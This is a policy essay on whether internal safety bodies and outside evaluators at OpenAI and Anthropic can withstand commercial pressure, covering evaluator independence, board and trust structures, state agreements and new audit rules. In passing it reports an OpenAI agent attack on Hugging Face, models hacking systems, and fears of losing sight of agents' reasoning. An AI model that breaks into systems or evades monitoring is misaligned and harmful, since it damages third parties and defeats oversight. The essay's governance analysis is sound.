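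Neither response contradicts Reuters outright. Anthropic disputed the description of "all" its discussions and confirmed that it approves some reports. OpenAI denied wanting control over the full text, which leaves open how much control it wanted over parts. The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are better evidence than either statement, and they give METR real freedom. Anthropic may have intended this from the start, or the evaluators may have bargained for it.

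Evaluators may also soften a report without any contract requiring it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents.

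METR and Redwood's reasoning is sensible, because a harsh report that ends all future investigations could do more harm than good. But the same reasoning means a company can influence a report without asking for anything. They deserve credit for admitting this, since readers could not have discovered it otherwise. Guaranteed access and funding, which the Forum's fourth and fifth conditions partly cover, would reduce the pressure on future investigators.

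### The dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated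 Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three describe in their letter. The company wrote that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it remained committed to embedded evaluators. It did not want a public back-and-forth about individual employees. Its full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

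Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without exposing the same secrets or violating former employees' privacy. The researchers' accounts are specific and agree with each other, but all three have an interest in the dispute, and they don't claim to know everything OpenAI found.

The effect on other employees is much the same whoever is right. Someone at OpenAI who has to brief an evaluator now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outside groups, but doesn't know exactly what they did wrong. The careful response is to say as little as possible. Apollo's list of authorised employees may even help, because people on it have clear permission to talk. A written rule about what employees may tell evaluators would help more, particularly if it protected employees who make honest mistakes, which OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving"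 of.

The SSC could ask to see the investigation and judge whether the dismissals were justified. It would have to rely on OpenAI's files but could also hear the researchers' side. The committee is not known to have replied publicly to the researchers' letter.

Balesni also said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. When Balesni asked colleagues why, nobody had a good answer.

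### Whether the evaluators are independent

All of this assumes that evaluators with access would report bad news. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has been mapping the industry's ties to academic research, doubts that they are independent enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the money and careers behind the Forum's members and found that many belong to a network that grew on donations from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. His example is the chief executive of Guidelight, who previously worked for OpenAI and for a charity in this network.

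Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assess oil companies. He also uses METR's own conflict-of-interest policy to criticize the Forum. Under that policy, staff should consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks many outsiders would.

People involved in the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1, the Forum's standard of about 19 pages for independent evaluations. The Forum's letter cites it as an example of the terms that companies and evaluators should adopt. This is the only reply that Bak-Coleman reports, and it did not satisfy him. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists five loopholes:

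- **Jobs.** AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff work for the company or its direct competitors at the same time. It doesn't ask about a job they left last month, recent consulting or a pending offer.
- **Competitors.** The company under evaluation may not control the evaluator, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. It only requires disclosure of a competitor's stake.
- **Personal ties.** Bak-Coleman finds the standard too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In an invented example, a founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and then evaluates it.
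- **Future access.** An evaluator may be gentle now in order to get invited back.
- **Donors.** The people who fund an evaluator may have stakes in AI companies that nobody has to disclose.

Bak-Coleman supports some of these with real cases. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, while the checklist correctly recorded that nobody was working for both METR and Anthropic at once. Bak-Coleman links to METR's disclosures for this, so METR apparently told readers about the talks even though the checklist didn't require it. In his other METR example, a researcher left OpenAI and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. The checklist in that report doesn't show the earlier job.

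Goodfire shows why an evaluator's ties to competitors are a problem. It now assesses OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, though Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He reasonably takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but an evaluator doesn't look independent to outsiders when its client has tried to buy it.

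The loophole about jobs seems the easiest to close, because other fields already have rules for it. Authors in the scientific journal *PNAS* must disclose competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. The two main American heart associations let people with relevant ties discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Evaluators could adopt both rules and still use the knowledge of former AI company employees, who are among the few people qualified to do this work.

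Evaluators' dependence on the company for future access is much harder to fix, and it is the part of Bak-Coleman's criticism that the evidence supports best. METR and Redwood themselves say that concern about future invitations influenced how they wrote about OpenAI, whereas Bak-Coleman doesn't show that a donor or a former job changed any finding. METR takes no money from the companies for such work, and even an evaluator with perfect disclosures and no financial ties would face the same pressure as long as the company decides whom to invite back.

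## Whether the body's powers survive pressure

An AI company can stop inviting an outside evaluator whenever it likes. Its own safety body should be harder to get rid of, because a committee that the company can dissolve after an unwelcome decision isn't much of a check. A safety body's durability is the difficulty of weakening it, which managers, investors or staff could try to do in three ways:

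- They could remove its members, or change the rules so that the members have to leave.
- They could change its mandate, for example by narrowing the range of decisions that need its approval.
- They could leave the members and the mandate alone and ignore or work around what the body decides.

Legal protection consists of charters, contracts and share rights that a court would enforce. Practical power is what the body can get people to do, which can differ from its legal protection. A director whom nobody can legally dismiss may still give in if the engineers threaten to leave, and an adviser with no legal rights may get her way because the chief executive needs to keep her.

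### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's old board had strong legal protection. Its directors chose their own successors, controlled the commercial business through the nonprofit, and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). Venture capitalists and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for Altman's return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that the employees also had money at stake, since they held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion. Altman was back within days. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo, now a member of the SSC, kept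 his seat.

The directors reversed their own decision because they would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no staff. No court or shareholder vote had forced them to.

The WilmerHale review attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, but the episode still shows that a formal power can fail under pressure. The directors' reasons for using that power probably affected how much pressure they faced. Employees heard little about why the board fired Altman, and they had to choose between him and the board. If the SSC halted a model because of alarming test results, some employees would probably agree, and nobody would have to lose a job.

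It is also unclear whether the directors were bound to lose. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) pointed out that prediction markets had often put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50%, so the dismissal might have held in slightly different circumstances. Another replied that the odds reflected only how little the traders knew. The reply seems right, since people can be uncertain about an outcome that is already settled, but it doesn't prove that the directors were bound to lose.

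### The board that Unilever could not remove

The closest precedent outside AI is the board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to reserve nine of the 11 board seats for independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by each other. The independent directors were to protect the company's social mission and brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) present this history as a warning to investors in OpenAI and Anthropic.

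The arrangement avoided open conflict for two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. The Unilever-appointed chief executive added a sentence to the announcement against the board's wishes. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what he needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025. That December, Ben & Jerry's set new term limits and ousted the board's chair.

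The directors were almost impossible to remove for 25 years, but they did not control the people who carried out their decisions. The SSC could have a similar problem if managers dispute a halt, because it has no known staff and the engineers work for the commercial company.

Fried and Reiter conclude that directors who can override investors may do too much as well as too little. They argue that such directors at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried told Gioino that the OpenAI directors who cared about safety were gone while Altman was still there. This is a serious objection to protecting a safety body as strongly as possible, though it rests on only two cases, one of them a political dispute at an ice cream company. Fried also discloses a possible conflict of interest, since he gave expert testimony in a private arbitration related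 to a dispute that the paper covers.

### Who controls Anthropic's trust

Anthropic could design its structure from scratch. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public interest but are not directly accountable to the public. The Trust was supposed to fix this by electing some of the directors.

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. The trustees have since chosen new ones themselves, and Anthropic says the Trust appointed its newest member, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called selecting five people for such a job "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

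Vacancies can weaken a trust without anyone removing a trustee. Kingston, a business ethics professor, counted only three trustees before the company went public: Bernanke, the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah and Richard Fontaine. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who now sits on OpenAI's SSC, left in 2024. Kingston thought the remaining trustees were less well placed to represent concerns about losing control of AI, although Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that danger. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

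The Trust's share of the board has grown. Under the 2023 terms, it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Under the 2026 prospectus, it elects four of seven. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority, but one of them, Jay Kreps, left the board in May.

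The four seats may not all go to outsiders. Kingston came to think that Anthropic was counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as one of the Trust's appointees, and thezvi also describes one of the four seats as "trickier" than the rest. If she holds one of the four, the Trust's outside appointees fill only three of the seven seats.

The other votes at Anthropic depend on five classes of shares. The table combines descriptions from thezvi, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

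| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Almost nothing |
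| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors, and almost nothing else |

With 50.1% of the vote, the founders decide who fills the three seats that the Trust doesn't control, as well as general matters such as shareholder proposals. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of them directs it. Four people can therefore outvote all the public shareholders. The founders keep this power no matter how many ordinary shares they own, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing new ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

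Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the one that requires an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. A structure meant to make the board more independent has thus let an executive help choose director candidates, though the Trust still decides who fills its own seats.

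### Stein-Perlman's doubts and what the prospectus settled

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, argued that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had disclosed that a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large that supermajority had to be. Stein-Perlman suspected that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to form one. Anthropic had also not published the trust agreement or confirmed that the Trust had elected anyone.

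Some commenters thought "powerless" was too strong. One argued that the word would fit only if investors could override the Trust easily, for instance by a simple majority, and that Anthropic's statements ruled this out. Stein-Perlman replied that investors could still "hold an axe over the Trust" without ever using it.

Another commenter suggested that Anthropic might be hiding its trust's strength rather than its weakness, because investors had just watched OpenAI's board nearly destroy a company. Anthropic's clients and investors did worry about this, and during the 2023 crisis the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. That is good news for investors, but a critic could take it to mean that the trustees could never dismiss the chief executive against the investors' wishes.

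Later disclosures answered several of these questions. The Trust has now elected directors, and the Class N shares that Google and Amazon receive carry almost no votes. Insiders now seem to hold most of the power to override the Trust. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule it if the employees vote with them. Stokel-Walker adds that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

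This makes a revolt by outside investors less likely, but in 2023 OpenAI's employees were the ones who made the board's position impossible. At Anthropic, employees would have a formal vote as well as the option of leaving. Their vote may be less driven by financial self-interest, because Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Still, the people who can overrule the Trust include the managers it is supposed to check.

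Before the prospectus was public, Fried defended Anthropic's override as a "kill switch" that makes the arrangement workable. He expects trustees to back off when investors really object, because the trustees don't want to lose their positions. A safety advocate could accept this and still conclude that the Trust would give way when stopping is most expensive.

Once most of the founders have left, their special share disappears, and thezvi expects the Trust to run the company. The board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

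### Who can stop a release, and who changed the pause pledge

The Trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, only elect directors who might. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The prospectus leaves unclear who has the final say on a release, and public accounts of it don't mention any power for the committee to block a model. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on severe risks, left the judgment about a model's safeguards to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer".

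That policy also contained Anthropic's best-known safety promise, to pause if its safeguards weren't good enough for its models. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would now pause on these grounds only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. That could well be true, but the promise no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

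Under the earlier version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Trust. The trustees had no veto. By Anthropic's account, the Trust's appointees didn't become a majority of the board until April, two months after the change. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what the trustees advised, and they may have agreed with the new policy.

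OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI must publish the Charter that contains it, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't in the commercial company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

### What the memorandum protects at OpenAI

The SSC's power to halt a release has better legal protection, because OpenAI agreed to it with a state. Three paragraphs of the California Attorney General's memorandum also protect the nonprofit that the committee belongs to:

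- **Paragraph 2** ties the nonprofit's control to its Class N shares. While it holds them, only its board can appoint the commercial company's directors, and it can also remove them. Whether to give up the shares is the nonprofit board's own decision.
- **Paragraph 7** requires the nonprofit's written approval before the commercial company changes its stated mission or its governance guidelines, sells itself or its major assets, or issues more Class N shares. The company also needs approval for most new shares that can vote in the election of directors, and for changes to its founding documents that would particularly hurt the holder of the Class N shares.
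- **Paragraph 19** requires the nonprofit to give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. The same applies if either organisation wants to move its headquarters out of California.

Under these rules, investors and managers can't take control away from the nonprofit unless its directors agree, and nearly all of those directors also sit on the commercial board. Critics saw this problem from the start. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent organisation. It cited Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, coalition member Orson Aguilar said the nonprofit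 is still under the influence of the business it supposedly oversees.

The Attorney General can use the 21 days to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, demand more information and prepare to go to court, but the period does not give him a veto. A notice without all the required information doesn't count as filed, so OpenAI can't start the 21 days with a vague letter.

The SSC has weaker protection than the nonprofit's control of the company. Before a material change to the committee's authority, the nonprofit must give the Attorney General "advance notice", which could be as little as a day. Amendments to the contract that contains the approval right go to him "promptly", so he may see them only after they take effect. OpenAI would almost certainly break paragraph 11 if it abolished the power to halt a release, but it could narrow the definition of a safety decision without such an obvious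 breach.

The members have even less protection. Paragraph 10 names Zico Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but doesn't guarantee that he will stay. The chair must be a nonprofit director with no seat on the commercial company's board, so the nonprofit's board could replace Kolter at any time with Christiano, or with a newcomer who asks fewer questions. The memorandum has no equivalent of Schuett and colleagues' rule that a company should never remove members over the substance of a decision.

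### What shareholders could do to a board of nine

The outside shareholders' right to remove up to a third of the commercial board in any 12 months gives them a limited way to put pressure on it. Suppose the board has nine members, as it did in September 2026, and votes five to four for a long pause in training:

1. The shareholders remove three of the five directors who supported the pause. The six who are left oppose it by four to two.
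2. The nonprofit can fill the empty seats, and only the nonprofit can. If it appoints three people who support the pause, the vote is five to four again.
3. If it hesitates for a month, the opponents have a month in which to restart the training.
4. A year after the first removals, the shareholders can remove three more directors. They could remove all nine original directors in a little over two years.

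Shareholders can't take over the board by removing directors, because they don't choose the replacements. But directors who support expensive pauses could lose their seats, and a director who wants to stay may be less willing to support one. The SSC could still refuse a later release, because it belongs to the nonprofit and shareholders can't remove anyone from it.

Removing a director takes a two-thirds vote. That is hard to win over the nonprofit's opposition while it holds 26% of the shares, because about 90% of the other shareholders' votes would have to favor removal. If new share issues reduced its stake to 10%, about 74% would be enough.

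### Who can go to court

California can enforce the memorandum in the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The two attorneys general can also enforce the duties of the nonprofit's directors. Not For Private Gain argues that they could, in principle, intervene if the SSC failed to halt a dangerous model for commercial reasons. California's November 2026 lawsuit shows that the state is willing to sue OpenAI.

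This protection still depends on two elected officials, whose successors may have other priorities. If California decided not to act on a breach, advocates and employees could campaign and publish reports, but they probably couldn't sue to enforce the memorandum because they are not parties to it.

Anthropic has no known agreement of this kind with a state. Its Trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected their job. Under the 2023 terms, the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. Stein-Perlman found this provision puzzling, but one of his commenters explained that somebody has to be able to enforce any trust. At Anthropic, the Trust may have to override the interests of those who hold this right.

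### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and OpenAI has filed to do the same. A listing gives more people the right to sue. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit with the public interest, but only if they hold 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for Anthropic, 2% would have cost $30 billion. A wealthy safety advocate could now afford to bring a case, but winning it would be much harder because Delaware law gives directors a lot of room in how they strike the balance.

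A stock market listing also increases the pressure on a safety body. Employees can see every day what a delay costs them, and they can sell their shares if they expect one. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That warning may help the company in court if investors claim they weren't told, but it won't stop the share price from falling on the day of a halt.

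OpenAI's stock market listing could threaten the legal protections themselves. Fried told Gioino that if the nonprofit's control made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreements. OpenAI can't change the memorandum alone, and California has less reason to make concessions after the Hugging Face attack. But the state would have to weigh the SSC's powers against jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI could argue that investors won't pay for the next generation of models under the current terms.

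## Whether an internal body can do without regulation

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, had more legal power over OpenAI than the SSC has today. In May 2024 they argued in *The Economist* that governments have to regulate AI companies. They had once believed that OpenAI could govern itself, but their experience changed their minds. "We believe that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives," they wrote (quoted in Business Insider, *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern*, 2024).

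The full argument against relying on internal bodies has three premises:

1. A safety body gets its powers from the company, which can take them back or work around them.
2. Commercial pressure grows with the stakes, so the body is weakest when people most need it.
3. If the body fails, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the company.

If all three premises are true, no internal body can be enough, however well designed. Toner and McCauley's experience bears mainly on the second, and other critics have argued more directly for the other two.

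### Powers that come from the company

Caputo (2024) pointed out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that OpenAI's board would need information to overrule the chief executive, and that it relied on the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members he chose, to provide it.

Caputo proposes copying independent agencies such as the US Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. At OpenAI, the board would ratify appointments to SAG, SAG's members would have protection against dismissal, and money set aside in advance would fund their work. He accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise help deliver AI's benefits.

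The company would still have to grant these protections, and it could later withdraw them. Defenders of internal bodies can reply that the law can make such protections permanent. US law does this for audit committees, and the October 2025 memorandum partly does it for the SSC. This is a good reply, but it supports the critics' main point, because someone outside the company has to make the protections binding. Caputo himself thinks some external regulation would still be necessary after his reforms.

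### Pressure that grows with the stakes

Helen Toner told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line" (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). She said that at some companies the launch date determines how much safety work staff can do, when they should keep working until the model meets a clear safety standard. According to TechTarget, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told the same hearing that the whole industry has incentives to deploy quickly.

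The evidence for this premise is mixed. Altman's dismissal is a poor test because it apparently wasn't about safety. In 2026, with much more money at stake than in 2023, OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The cost of an accident had also risen. A company whose agents break into other people's systems can expect lawsuits, so even managers who care only about profit have some reason to be careful.

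But a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a release would earn a company $20 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the release is bad for the world. If the company is worth $1 trillion, though, its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, and the release looks profitable. A safety body that thinks like a prudent shareholder would approve it. The gap between the expected damage and the company's expected loss widens as models become more dangerous, because the possible damage can grow much faster than the company's value.

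### Harm to people with no say

In the example, other people bear most of the expected damage. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI should run the tests that led to the July 2026 attack. At the hearing covered in The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, Saunders argued that the public and scientists must help decide how to reduce a risk that a technology imposes on everyone.

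Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, makes the same complaint about Altman, who had said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. She writes that nobody elected him to make that trade. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Respondents gave up nothing by accepting a hypothetical slowdown, but a majority that large probably reflects a real preference.

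The OpenAI Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission, and Anthropic's Trust exists to serve humanity's long-term benefit, so companies can argue that their safety bodies already represent the public. But the public can't vote the directors or trustees out, and can hardly ever sue them. Regulation only partly solves this, because an American regulator answers to American voters, and an escaped model could attack a hospital in Jakarta.

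### What an internal body does better

A regulator usually learns less than an internal body could, and learns it later. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a partial pause within a day of reaching its conclusion about Astra's hacking abilities. No public agency could have reviewed the test results that quickly unless it already had people inside the company.

This advantage exists only if somebody inside is looking, as the July attack showed. An internal body may also see a danger clearly and still approve the release, as in the trillion-dollar example.

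Toner acknowledged that regulators also face difficulty because the science of measuring AI's risks is very immature. Companies often cite this as a reason to wait. She replied that the companies keep building more capable systems anyway, and proposed measures that don't require settled science, such as reporting duties, whistleblower protection and a federal authority to license outside auditors. Companies could show these auditors information they can't publish.

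The argument therefore supports regulation, but internal bodies still have a use. A law can require a company to have a safety body, give the body rights that managers can't remove, and require outside checks on it. The body can then make the decisions that need to be made quickly. Several outside rules, including the EU's Code of Practice, are now meant to do some of this.

### The White House accord

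On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. It is one page long. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes almost in full:

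| Layer | What each company agreed to do | What it can decide for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways | How good the controls must be |
| Internal team | Empower a team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that problems get fixed | Whether the team is independent of the managers it checks |
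| External auditor | Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Which auditor to hire, what to show it and what to publish |
| Board committee | Designate an independent committee of the board to oversee the work, receive reports from the teams running the controls and from internal and external auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | What "independent" means, and whether the committee can stop a model |

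The last layer would give a committee like the SSC reports from auditors as well as managers, which no public document provides for now. The committee would have to ensure that someone fixes the problems, but the accord gives it no power to halt a model in the meantime. The auditor would check only whether controls work "as intended", so controls that the company designed to be too weak could still pass.

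The accord doesn't specify which of OpenAI's two boards should supply the committee. OpenAI could designate the SSC, which belongs to the nonprofit, or the Audit & Risk Committee that the California memorandum requires at the commercial company. The accord could bring a larger change at xAI, which had no publicly known safety body.

All of this is voluntary. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would not break any law. The signatories wrote that turning the steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops, and that they are committed to them in any case. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no set method of testing.

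On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has named an auditor, but they will learn much less about the committee's meeting unless the company publishes something about it.

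### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), the first US law to require outside audits of frontier AI companies. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

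According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. The framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from using models in-house, and how it governs these decisions. If the framework requires a board committee to approve certain releases, an auditor could ask to see the approvals. But the company writes the framework, so it could avoid this check by giving the committee only a vague role.

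The rules on auditors are stricter than those in the White House accord. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed requirements for auditors' competence and for screening out conflicts of interest. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law also reduces one of the pressures on evaluators, because a company that must hire an auditor every year can't respond to a harsh report by ending outside audits. It may still be able to choose a more lenient auditor next time.

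The bill's enforcement is fairly weak. The version lawmakers passed lets only the state's attorney general seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation, and gives private citizens no right to sue, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity from a failed audit would probably cost more. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, which gives companies time to release several more major models before the first audit.

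Neither California nor New York required independent audits as of July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the three states. Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed measures less direct than requiring audits. SB 813, in its original form, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers of certified models could use it as a defence if sued over harm. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with a state agency, which would also accept reports of misconduct.

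Critics have more reason to worry about the first idea, because developers would gravitate to the most lenient certifier, and injured people might then find it harder to win in court. A register of auditors is safer, but it doesn't require any AI company to hire an auditor.

An audit doesn't fix anything by itself, either. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, says that outside testers can't change what companies do unless companies are also required to fix the deficiencies the testers find. Otherwise, she says, evaluations could end up as "a checkbox exercise". OpenAI supports a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require companies to embed outside evaluators. It had also proposed a federal framework in June 2026, based partly on recent state laws, as *Democratic Governance of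 Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes. So OpenAI itself does not claim that its internal bodies are enough, though it may also prefer one federal law it helped shape to several state laws.

### The industry's planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also working on an organisation of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test advanced models before release, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The companies were still considering whether it should also assess models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be its chief executive.

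OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. By early December they had not publicly launched it.

Their model is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and it can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Austin argues that FINRA works only because the SEC backs it, and that SAFA has no equivalent. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body with US government backing. The companies went ahead without that backing,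 so for now a member that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

SAFA could still help an internal safety body. Delaying a model while competitors carry on is one of the hardest things for a committee like the SSC to do, and a common standard would make it easier if the competitors followed it. The standard would also give the committee's members a benchmark that the company's managers had not written alone.

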